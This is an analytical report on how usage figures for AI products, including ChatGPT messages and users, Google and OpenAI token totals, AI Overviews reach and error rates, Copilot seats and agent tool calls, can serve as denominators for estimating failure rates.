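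The published totals may make growth between 2024 and 2025 look somewhat faster than it was. People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, but the researchers' dataset includes messages from logged-out users only from March 2025 onward. If the published totals come from the same records, only the 2025 total includes these messages.

### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI continues this research as Signals, a set of public charts and data files that it launched in February 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It gives the shares by age group, the country ranks, and monthly shares of messages by topic and by whether they are related to work. It does not give a total number of messages.

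This omission is built into the data files. OpenAI's documentation for the first release lists only two kinds of metric, a share of messages or a rank. Each month's shares come from a sample of 100,000 messages, and OpenAI adds random noise to them so that nobody can learn anything about a particular message. The sample is large enough for common topics, because a true share of 1% would have a sampling error of about ±0.06 percentage points before the added noise.

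The first release rounds shares to the nearest 0.1%, so a rare topic with a share below 0.05% appears as zero, even though 0.05% of 18 billion weekly messages is 9 million. That release also groups messages into seven broad topics. "Practical guidance", for example, combines health with tutoring, creative ideas and how-to advice, so the global shares can't show how many messages could have led to bad medical advice. The study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, similarly criticizes aggregate reports for using categories that outsiders can't look inside.

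A country's rank is even less informative about volume. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), Japan rises from 43rd to 35th in messages per person between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI notes that such changes reflect "relative movement, not total usage". Japan could have climbed eight places with a small or a large increase in use, depending on how quickly use grew in the countries just above it.

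OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports user growth as an index, which divides each region's weekly users by that region's number in July 2023. A region with an index of 20 could have grown from 1 million users to 20 million or from 5 million to 100 million. The same post reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but OpenAI has not published the starting level.

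Shares from Signals can still be converted into message counts using a total from another source. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of all messages create, analyse or retrieve images and other media. Applied to the July 2025 total, that would be 1.4 billion messages a week, but this isn't a reliable count for either year because the share dates from 2026 and the total from 2025. OpenAI could fix this by publishing its total message count each month alongside the shares.

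### What counts as an active user

News reports often compare assistants using user counts over different periods. PYMNTS, for example, compared Gemini's 950 million monthly users with ChatGPT's nearly 1 billion weekly users. A monthly count also includes people who came only once that month, so these similar numbers don't mean that the two assistants are similar in size.

Gemini's 950 million monthly users could correspond to between about 220 million and 950 million weekly users. A monthly count is at least as large as the average weekly count in that month and at most about 4.3 times as large, because a 30-day month contains 4.3 weeks and every monthly user was active in at least one of them.

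Meta AI's 2024 figures were 400 million monthly users and 185 million weekly users, or 2.2 monthly users for each weekly user. At the same ratio, Gemini would have had about 440 million weekly users, less than half of ChatGPT's number. But the ratio depends on how often people return, so it could be quite different for another assistant.

Combining sources doesn't reliably give ChatGPT's own ratio of monthly to weekly users. ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* reports an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research company, that ChatGPT's app passed 1 billion monthly users in May 2026. OpenAI's latest weekly figure at the time was 900 million, which suggests a ratio of only 1.1. But Sensor Tower's estimate covers only the app, while OpenAI's figure also includes people who use ChatGPT in a browser.

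Estimating messages from monthly users also requires guessing how many of them are active in a given week. If Gemini's weekly users sent 25.7 messages each, as ChatGPT's did in July 2025, its 950 million monthly users would send between 5.7 billion and 24 billion messages a week. The true figure could fall outside this range if people use one assistant more heavily than the other.

The definition of an active user also varies. In its Signals post on adoption, OpenAI counts users who sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month. Someone who only reads an old conversation is not active under this rule, although another company could count that person. The January figure covers 25 to 31 December, a holiday week in many countries, so it may not be typical of January.

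OpenAI often describes its user counts as numbers of people. Altman spoke of 800 million "people", and OpenAI's post of August 2026 refers to "more than 1 billion people". But Chatterji and colleagues explain that logged-in users are counted by distinct email address, so a person with two accounts counts twice. Logged-out users are counted by browser cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Someone who clears their cookies, or uses a phone and a laptop in the same week, also counts twice. The researchers therefore expect the number of accounts to be somewhat higher than the number of people.

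Sharing an account has the opposite effect, since a family of four with one login may count as one user. Suppose that among 100 people, 20 have two accounts each, another 20 share accounts in pairs, and the rest have one each. Together they have 110 accounts, so the total is only 10% too high, but 40 of the 100 people are counted incorrectly. These errors could matter more than the 10% difference for a harm that builds up in one person over several weeks, because that person's history may be split across accounts or mixed with someone else's.

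Message totals are not affected when one person uses several accounts, because each message is counted once. If there were 10% more active accounts than people in July 2025, the 700 million accounts belonged to about 636 million people, and the same total of 18 billion messages works out to 28.3 per person instead of 25.7.

Minors and their messages are hard to count. OpenAI excludes users with a declared age under 18 from Signals, but does not mention such an exclusion in its headline announcements. Signals may still include minors who declared a false age or none. Neither source gives the number of minors or of their messages, so neither can be used to calculate how often ChatGPT fails when talking to them.

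The meaning of a user count can also change when the product changes. Fry told Kantrowitz that OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. After that, "a ChatGPT user" could be someone who asks for a recipe or someone who sets an agent to work for an hour. The user total would still measure how many accounts use ChatGPT, but it would be a worse guide to how many users failed agent actions could affect.

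## Tokens processed, and what they say about use

Some AI companies publish how many tokens their models process in a minute or a month. These counts include activity that totals of users and chat messages miss, such as requests from developers' own software. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption. But one request can take a few hundred tokens or many millions, so a token total does not show how many requests there were.

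### The published totals

One of the two series Google publishes counts the tokens processed each month across all its products. By Pichai's figures, this total rose from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* gives 980 trillion for June 2025. Pichai (2025) announced 1,300 trillion that October and said the total had grown more than 20 times in a year, so it must have been below 65 trillion in October 2024.

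The other series counts the tokens processed each minute through Google's model APIs. The figure was 7 billion in October 2025. Pichai's *Q4 earnings call* reported over 10 billion in early 2026, and his *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported over 16 billion in April. The figure was about 19 billion in May, and Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported about 22 billion in July.

AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports 32 billion for October 2026 and calls it a 40% increase, although 32 is 45% more than 22. The reported percentage and the rounded figures can both be right if the unrounded figures were, for example, 22.4 and 31.6 billion. ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) describes the same figure as four times the level of a year earlier, but the rounded figures give a ratio of 4.6.

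OpenAI has published token figures only for its API. OpenAI (2025) gave 6 billion tokens a minute at DevDay, its developer conference, on 6 October 2025. Its latest figure, more than 15 billion, comes from a funding announcement that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026) dates to 31 March 2026. At DevDay, Altman also gave a figure for 2023, which Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) records as 200 million a minute, but a transcript on the website Coconote has 300 million. By DevDay, API traffic had therefore grown either thirtyfold or twentyfold in two years.

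The table converts every figure to a 31-day month, which has 44,640 minutes.

| Date | Figure as published | Trillion tokens a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, all products** | | | |
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 9.7 | Pichai |
| May 2025 | About 480 trillion a month | 480 | Pichai |
| Jun 2025 | Over 980 trillion a month | 980 | The Decoder |
| Oct 2025 | Over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 | Pichai |
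| May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 | Pichai |
| **Google, model APIs** | | | |
| Oct 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 312 | Pichai |
| Early 2026 | Over 10 billion a minute | 446 | Pichai |
| Apr 2026 | Over 16 billion a minute | 714 | Pichai |
| May 2026 | About 19 billion a minute | 848 | Pichai |
| Jul 2026 | About 22 billion a minute | 982 | Pichai |
| Oct 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 1,430 | AdExchanger |
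| **OpenAI, API** | | | |
| 2023 | 200 or 300 million a minute | 9 or 13 | Willison; Coconote |
| Oct 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 268 | OpenAI |
| Mar 2026 | Over 15 billion a minute | 670 | OpenAI |

These figures do not add up to an industry total, because they leave out Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance and many other companies that run models on a large scale. Adding those companies' counts to OpenAI's could count some tokens twice, since Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models.

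The conversion assumes each per-minute figure is an average. If a figure came from a busy hour with twice the usual traffic, the true monthly total would be half the estimate. Google and OpenAI may also split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence could count for more tokens at one company than at the other.

In May 2026, Google's APIs were processing about 850 trillion tokens a month, roughly a quarter of the company's total and about the same share as in October 2025. These shares assume that the total includes the APIs, which Pichai implied by presenting the two figures together. He did not break down the other three quarters.

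Google has changed how it describes the API series. Until April 2026, Pichai said that the tokens came "via direct API use by our customers". In May he referred instead to "our model APIs", which could also include use by Google's own staff. Google's internal AI developer tools processed more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, or about 2.1 billion a minute. If Google started counting these tokens in May, they would account for about two-thirds of the rise from 16 to 19 billion a minute. But in July Pichai compared the new figure of 22 billion with the earlier 16 billion, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same series.

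### How a token count grows without more use

Suppose someone sends ten messages of 100 tokens each in a chat and gets ten replies of 300 tokens each. The person sees 4,000 tokens of text, but the model processes many more.

Most of the difference comes from rereading. A language model does not remember earlier calls, so the software sends it the whole conversation again with every new message. With n messages of u tokens and replies of r tokens, the total is

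(u + r) × n(n + 1)/2

For the ten messages above, this gives 400 × 55, or 22,000 tokens. For twenty messages it gives 84,000, so doubling the messages nearly quadruples the tokens. The effect is small in typical chats, which often have only one to three turns, but large for agents, which may make hundreds of model calls in a single run.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps count as tokens even if the user never sees them. Images, sound and video also become tokens, and the model may process them again at every turn. A service may also use tokens without a user's request, for example by running a model to summarise a finished conversation.

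The table adds these effects to the same ten-message conversation. The sizes are invented, and we assume the software drops the hidden reasoning after each reply.

| What the model processes | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The visible text, once | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Earlier text, reread at each turn | 18,000 | 22,000 |
| 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per reply | 20,000 | 42,000 |
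| One photo of 1,000 tokens, read ten times | 10,000 | 52,000 |
| An automatic summary of 200 tokens, after rereading the text | 4,200 | 56,200 |

The total is now 14 times the visible text, although the person has still sent only ten messages.

Caching makes the total harder to interpret. When a model receives text it has recently processed, the provider can reuse the stored results at a lower cost. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists separate prices for input, cached input and output, but neither Google nor OpenAI specifies in its announcements whether the headline count includes cached tokens. In the example, 27,000 of the 56,200 tokens are repeated text or image content that a cache could supply during the chat. A company that left them out would report 29,200 tokens.

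A video can add far more tokens than a photo. If a system turned each second of video into 250 tokens, one question about a ten-minute clip would take 150,000 tokens. Generated images are probably a small part of Google's total. Pichai reported that users had created more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026. Even if each image took 1,000 tokens and users had made all of them in that month, they would account for less than 2% of the month's 3.2 quadrillion tokens.

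Automatic processing is likely to grow as companies introduce agents that work in the background. In May 2026, Pichai presented Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs around the clock on Google's servers. AdExchanger reports that Google's own use of its models generated more than 1.5 billion pieces of advertising material in the third quarter of 2026. Such work can fail too, so it belongs in the denominator for some failure rates, but it doesn't add to the number of messages people send.

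### The Decoder's criticism of Google's totals

When Google announced that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* called the figure "mostly window dressing". The article argued that the number measured computing effort more than actual use, and that it had probably grown mainly because Google introduced reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can run dozens of processing steps in response to even a simple "Hi". It said the total probably also included images, sound and video, which Google did not report separately.

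Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version, according to The Decoder. If tokens per request had risen by the same factor across all of Google's traffic, the fiftyfold rise in tokens between May 2024 and May 2025 would have required only about three times as many requests. That is an extreme case, because Google runs many models and the test questions were presumably harder than most requests.

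Google's later figures support part of this criticism. Tokens and requests can grow at very different rates, but tokens do not always grow faster. Pichai reported in October 2025 that queries in the Gemini app had tripled since the second quarter, while Google's total tokens had risen by only about a third since June. Over the year to May 2026, daily requests in the app grew more than sevenfold and total tokens grew 6.7-fold, while monthly users only slightly more than doubled. The token total also includes Google's other products, so these comparisons cannot show how tokens per request changed in the app.

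The Decoder also wrote that growth had slowed, because the total had risen by 320 trillion in the months after June 2025, compared with about 500 trillion between May and June alone. The total then more than doubled by May 2026. Token growth can slow because models become more efficient or the mix of tasks changes, so a few slow months do not necessarily mean that use has slowed.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Pichai reported that since its launch, Gemini 3 Pro had processed three times as many tokens a day as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have received three times as many requests, or the same number of requests, each using three times as many tokens.

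### From tokens to tasks

Google's APIs processed 848 trillion tokens in May 2026. Converting that total into a number of tasks requires dividing it by an average number of tokens per task, so halving the assumed average doubles the estimate.

The stress-testing experiments described earlier used about 900 tokens for a short chat reply, 600 of input and 300 of output. If every API request were that size, 848 trillion tokens would be about 942 billion replies.

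For a long coding run, suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 200 actions, which requires 201 model calls. In each call it writes 300 tokens, and each action returns another 700 tokens of results. The model therefore has 1,000 more tokens to read at each step. Its input over the whole run is

201 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 200) = 22.11 million tokens

The agent also writes about 60,000 tokens, which brings the total to 22.2 million. Only about 210,000 of these tokens are new, and the rest are repeated input that a cache could supply.

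| If all 848 trillion tokens came from | Tokens per task | Tasks a month | Failures at 1 in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat replies | 900 | 942 billion | 9.4 million |
| Long coding runs, without cached tokens | 210,300 | 4.0 billion | 40,000 |
| Long coding runs, all tokens | 22.2 million | 38 million | 380 |

The number of tasks behind the same token total could therefore vary by a factor of about 25,000. The number of agent actions could range from zero, if all the traffic were chat, to about 7.7 billion, if all of it were coding runs with every token counted.

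Real traffic is a mixture of tasks, but a rough idea of the mixture does not help much, because a token total mostly reflects the heaviest tasks even when nearly all tasks are light. If one task in 1,000 were a long coding run and the rest were short replies, the coding runs would use 96% of the tokens. The average would be about 23,000 tokens per task, which gives 37 billion tasks.

The heaviest users go through far more tokens than the average user. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman said that "the token leader at OpenAI", apparently an employee, used about 100 billion tokens a month, and that someone elsewhere used even more. That 100 billion is as many tokens as a million average ChatGPT users would have used in a month in July 2025, assuming 900 tokens per message and so about 100,000 tokens per user. It would also cover about 4,500 of the long coding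 runs above, or 145 a day.

API use is also concentrated in a small number of organisations. In April 2026, Pichai reported that 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the past year, and that 35 of them had reached 10 trillion, so together they processed at least 645 trillion. By July, nearly 500 customers had passed 1 trillion, while more than 9 million developers were building with Google's models each month. If a failure is caused by one large customer's setup, that customer's trillions of tokens may therefore count as a single trial.

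### What token counts are good for

Token counts are useful for tracking load, the amount of work a company's computers have to do. Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion in May. The number of Google engineers cannot have grown sixfold in that time, so a count of users would have missed most of this increase. Tokens per engineer must have risen, probably because engineers gave more work to agents.

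Large customers can distort such trends by switching suppliers. Pichai said in May that top companies were processing about 1 trillion tokens a day, apparently across all their AI suppliers. If a company of that size moved all its work to Google, it would add about 31 trillion tokens a month, or nearly 4% of Google's API traffic at the time, even if overall AI use stayed the same.

Token counts can also help check other estimates. Google processed 2,350 trillion tokens outside its APIs in May 2026. The Gemini app had just over 900 million monthly users. If the app accounted for all of these tokens, each user would have needed about 2.6 million a month. At 900 tokens per message, that would be about 94 messages a day, compared with fewer than four for an average ChatGPT user in July 2025. Either Gemini messages take far more than 900 tokens, or most of the total comes from other products.

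The ChatGPT usage study left out the API, which could account for a large part of OpenAI's traffic. At 900 tokens per message, the study's 18 billion messages a week would be about 72 trillion tokens a month. OpenAI's API processed about 268 trillion a month at the rate announced in October 2025. ChatGPT would match that only if its messages averaged about 3,400 tokens, which is possible, since the ten-message example above averaged 5,620.

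A token total can also set limits on the number of model calls. If every call uses between 100 and 1 million tokens, Google's API traffic in May was between 850 million and 8.5 trillion calls. These limits would rule out a claim of 100 trillion calls a month, but they are too far apart to give a useful estimate of how many calls fail.

Tokens are the right denominator only when a failure can affect each token separately, for example when a server fault occasionally replaces one output token with a random one. Even then, only output tokens should be counted, and the published totals do not separate them from input. Output is a third of the tokens in the short chat reply but only 0.27% in the long coding run. The monthly total of 848 trillion tokens could therefore include from 2.3 trillion to 283 trillion output tokens. If the fault affected one output token in a billion, it would produce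 between 2,300 and 283,000 wrong tokens a month.

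## AI features built into search, phones and office software

Many people encounter frontier AI models without opening a chat assistant. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links on many search pages, and Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Word, Excel and Outlook. Totals of chat messages don't include this use. Someone who types "chest pain left arm" into Google may only want links but gets a summary first. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) call the overviews arguably the most widely encountered form of generative AI and warn that many readers may not realise a machine wrote the answer.

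Companies also tend to report how many people use the host product, meaning the product that contains the AI feature. In May 2026, Pichai said that Google had 13 products with over a billion users each, and that its Gemini models were a big reason for their growth. Those user counts don't show how many people saw anything Gemini wrote.

### Four quantities

A usage figure for a built-in feature can measure any of four quantities:

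- **People who have the feature**, including those who never use it.
- **People shown an output** at least once in the period.
- **Outputs generated**, such as summaries, answers or drafts.
- **Outputs read or acted on**, which excludes those that people scroll past.

The share of people who encounter an AI feature can differ widely from the share of uses that trigger it. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that 58% made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 18% of the panel's 68,879 searches produced one. Together, these figures imply about 12,400 summaries for 522 people, or an average of 24 each. If one summary in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, about 12 summaries would have contained one, and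 they would have reached at most about 12 people, or 2.3% of the 522.

Reading is the hardest of the four to measure. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages with an overview, and ended their browsing session on 26% of those pages, compared with 16% of pages without one. But someone who ends a session may have believed the overview or may have given up. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) has the same limitation, because a search without a click doesn't show what the person read. The number of overviews shown is therefore only an upper limit on exposure to harm that requires someone to rely on an answer.

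### Google's figures

Pichai said in May 2026 that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users. This is best understood as the number of people shown an overview, since they only have to search to see one. The figure had been 2 billion in July 2025, according to Xu and colleagues. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* that, over roughly the same period, the analytics company Similarweb's estimate of the share of searches with an overview rose from 15% to 43%. The number of users grew by a quarter while the share of searches nearly tripled, because each person counts once a month whether they see one overview or 50.

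AI Mode is a version of Google Search in which people choose to have AI answer their query and can ask follow-up questions. It had more than 1 billion monthly active users in July 2026, according to Pichai. Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* gives 75 million daily users for October 2025, but daily and monthly figures can't be compared to show how fast AI Mode grew. Mohan (2026) writes in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that queries had more than doubled every quarter since the launch a year earlier. Four doublings would be sixteenfold growth, but calculating the number of outputs also requires a starting figure.

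Drecksler also reports Similarweb's estimate of 279 million AI Mode visits in May 2026. That figure can't include all of this use, because a billion monthly users must make at least a billion visits.

Pichai reported that in June 2026 more than 140 million users "engaged with" Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video, on the page where people watch videos. This figure is closest to the number of people shown an output, although it might include some who opened the feature without asking anything.

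When Pichai announced new features for Gemini in Chrome and Gmail during 2026, he gave no user counts for those features or for Gemini on Android phones. The number of people who use Chrome, Gmail or Android is only an upper limit on the number who have Gemini in those products.

Some of the search figures may soon lose their meaning. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google is merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience. It also reports more than 50 billion visual searches a month, some of which may not produce any AI-written text.

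### Office software and phones

Microsoft reports paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each seat is a licence for one person, so the count measures how many people have the feature. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is "more about getting intense…"* gives 15 million seats for January 2026 and more than 20 million for April. WTOP News' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (2026) gives more than 30 million for July. Employers usually buy the seats, and Outlook Business' *Microsoft Reports Strong Q4 as Azure Crosses $100 Billion, Revenue Rises 18%* (2026) reports that more organisations are giving Copilot to most of their office workers, some of whom presumably never asked for it.

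Microsoft mostly reports actual use as growth rates. Conversations per user nearly doubled in the year to July, according to Outlook Business. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that daily users grew nearly 50% in the quarter to September 2026 and more than fivefold in a year. If both yearly rates applied to the same users, daily conversations would have grown about tenfold, but neither report gives a starting number.

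According to The Decoder, Nadella said in April that Copilot had reached the same weekly usage level as Outlook. He presumably meant how often people with a Copilot seat use it, because Outlook has far more users overall. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers that pay by usage rose more than 75% in a quarter. A customer can be a company with tens of thousands of employees, so this isn't a count of people either.

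Windows Copilot, Apple's assistant features and Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Instagram all come with products that huge numbers of people already use, so the number of Windows PCs, iPhones or WhatsApp accounts is a poor estimate of how many people use the AI. If 2 billion people had an app with an assistant button and 5% of them pressed it in a given month, the assistant would have 100 million monthly users. Zuckerberg's 2024 count for Meta AI did measure use, but it is out of date.

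| Feature | Latest figure | Date | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Over 2.5 billion monthly users | May 2026 | People shown an output | Pichai |
| AI Mode | Over 1 billion monthly users | Jul 2026 | People shown an output, at their own request | Pichai |
| Ask YouTube | Over 140 million users in the month | Jun 2026 | People shown an output, at their own request | Pichai |
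| 13 Google products | Over 1 billion users each | May 2026 | Users of the host products | Pichai |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Over 30 million paid seats | Jul 2026 | People who have the feature | WTOP News |
| Microsoft Copilot | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter | Sep 2026 | Growth in people who use it, without a level | Mint |

None of these figures is a count of outputs, so estimating the number of AI Overviews requires multiplying the number of searches by the share that show one.

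### How many searches show an overview

Estimates of this share range from 14% to 97%, mostly because researchers used different queries.

| Measured | Queries | Share with an overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | 68,879 searches by a US panel | 18% | Chapekis and colleagues |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | 55,393 trending US queries | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Jul 2026 | Similarweb data | About 43% | Search Engine Roundtable |
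| Jul 2026 | Semrush data | About 48% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| Published Sep 2026 | 499 chosen queries in English | 97.0% | *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* |

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google's public lists of trending searches, and half of them were about sport. Without the sports queries, the share that produced an overview rises from 13.7% to 17.8%. Wording matters more, since 64.7% of queries phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of the others. Their crawler searched for each trending query about equally often, regardless of how many people had typed it, so the share can't be multiplied by Google's total traffic without first weighting each query by how often people search for it.

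The Pew panel's searches already have this weighting because real people typed them. But the researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April for searches made throughout March, so some panellists may have seen a different page from the one collected. Google called the panel's searches a "skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Google could resolve the dispute by publishing the true share.

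The 97.0% comes from *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026). Overviews are nearly universal for some sets of queries, but those 499 queries are not a sample of ordinary traffic. The rate also varies by search engine. China's Baidu produced overviews for 82.0% of the Chinese queries but only 4.0% of the English ones.

The Similarweb and Semrush estimates in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) suit late 2026 best because they are recent and aim to cover all queries. The example below uses Similarweb's 43%.

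### How often an overview is wrong

In spring 2026 the New York Times published an accuracy test of Google's AI Overviews by Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi tested the overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. They were correct 85% of the time in October, with Google's Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3 (*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, syndicated in the Indian Express).

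Webb (2026) explains the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. If no overview appeared, the software tried again after a minute, up to several times. GPT-5 then compared each overview with the known answer. Oumi's own model checked whether the cited sources supported each claim, and people checked a small sample of both models' judgements.

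Webb's chart for Gemini 3 covers 1,609 questions, compared with the 4,326 searches in the press reports. Oumi analysed a question only if every citation in its overview linked to a specific passage that the software could find. The sampling error on a 9% error rate is about ±1.4 percentage points, but this selection could skew the rate by more than that if overviews with harder-to-trace sources are wrong more often. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both models, wrong answers fell from 11% (about 17) to 6% (about 9).

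Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. It prefers a smaller, fact-checked version that it made. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by about 3%. This only partly answers the objection, because three percentage points would be a third of the measured error rate. The reply also doesn't establish whether difficult trivia questions represent ordinary searches.

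An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if its other statements were false. Xu and colleagues instead split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims, about 13 per overview, and used an AI model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, disagreed with one another on 1.4% and didn't mention 7.0%. In total, 11.0% of claims lacked proper support. Webb gives a higher figure for unsupported claims, 33%, at least partly because Oumi checked only the cited passages, while Xu and colleagues checked the full pages. Neither 11% nor 33% is an error rate, because an unsupported claim can still be true.

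### Multiplying the figures

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to The Indian Express, which is about 13.7 billion a day. The number of wrong overviews a day is then

searches a day × share with an overview × error rate

| Share with an overview | Overviews a day | Wrong a day, at 9% | Wrong an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% (trending queries) | 1.9 billion | 169 million | 7 million |
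| 43% (Similarweb) | 5.9 billion | 530 million | 22 million |
| 48% (Semrush) | 6.6 billion | 592 million | 25 million |
| 100% (every search) | 13.7 billion | 1.2 billion | 51 million |

The press gave similar figures but did not always state the share of searches that show an overview. The Indian Express reported "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour, which is consistent with any share from about 40% up. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives 225 billion a year. If all 5 trillion searches a year showed an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, there would be 450 billion wrong answers, so Chandler's figure implies that half of all searches show one.

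The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), a summary labelled as AI generated, puts wrong or unsupported answers at "about 9-15% of search results". But the test measured errors as a share of overviews, and most searches probably don't show one. If 43% of searches show an overview, a 9% error rate among overviews means that 3.9% of searches show an overview with an error.

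If Google shows 5.9 billion overviews a day, the 2.5 billion monthly users it counts would see an average of about 71 each in a 30-day month. Pew panel members who saw any averaged 24 when 18% of searches showed an overview, and scaling that to 43% gives 57. The panel was American and the users are worldwide, so this is a rough check, but the 43% doesn't look absurd.

The error rate is the weaker part of the calculation, because the 530 million figure is based on the assumption that every overview is as likely to be wrong as an answer to a difficult trivia question. If the true rate were 3%, there would be 177 million wrong overviews a day. If only a fifth of overviews answered questions like SimpleQA's, those alone would produce 106 million errors a day, and the error rate for the rest could not be estimated from the test.

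The unit matters here too. If 5.9 billion overviews a day each contained 13 claims, and the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of those claims, there would be about 2 billion contradicted claims a day.

All these results could be somewhat low for late 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying in October that search queries were growing faster than at any time in the past five years. If searches had risen 10% since the 5 trillion figure, every total in the table would be 10% higher.

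### Errors of counting

A search engine can save an answer and show it again to the next person with the same query. If Google showed each overview ten times on average, the 5.9 billion overviews shown in a day would come from 590 million generated. At a 9% error rate, people would see 530 million wrong overviews, but the model would have generated 53 million. The number of overviews shown is the better guide to how many people could be misled, but the number generated is the right denominator for a fault that occurs while the model writes.

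Even without saved answers, one flaw can reach many readers who search for the same thing. On 2 April 2026, the day of the Artemis II launch, 32.1% of the queries that Xu and colleagues tried produced an overview, more than twice the average. One overview in their study described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although according to its sources the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. If a million people had read that claim, a daily total would have included a million wrong overviews from one mistake.

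A third problem is that the model behind a feature may be smaller than its name suggests. In April 2026, Pichai said that Google had upgraded AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3, a family of models of different sizes. In May, Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default in AI Mode, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *August 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) reports that Google had begun using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, for some overviews and AI Mode answers. Suppose a small model writes 80% of overviews and gets 10% of them wrong, while a larger one writes the rest and gets 5% wrong. The overall error rate would be 9%, or 530 million wrong overviews a day, but anyone who tested only the larger model would estimate 295 million. Oumi's test dates from February, before these changes, so the 9% error rate it found may no longer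 apply.

User counts for different features also overlap. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) puts the Gemini app at a billion monthly users. Adding the monthly users of AI Overviews, AI Mode and Ask YouTube brings the total to more than 4.6 billion, but that could be as few as 2.5 billion different people if everyone who used any of the other three also saw an AI Overview. User counts for the host products overlap even more. Five of Google's 13 largest products have more than 3 billion users each, and the counts for all 13 add up to at least 23 billion, nearly three times the world's population.

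## Actions taken by AI agents

An AI agent can delete a file or send an email, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone reads its answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software or sending messages to other agents. Companies publish counts of people who use agents, but counts of agents' actions are rare and depend heavily on how each company logs them.

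### What counts as an action

Agent actions are usually counted in tool calls. In a tool call, the model sends an instruction to the surrounding software, which carries it out and returns the result. One tool call can run several commands, and one command can change thousands of files or send thousands of web requests.

Suppose someone asks an agent to delete 1,000 old photos. The agent could write a script and run it, or delete the photos one at a time. It could also start ten helper agents, known as subagents, that each write and run a script for 100 photos.

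| What the log counts | One script | One photo at a time | Ten subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 | 1,000 | 30 |
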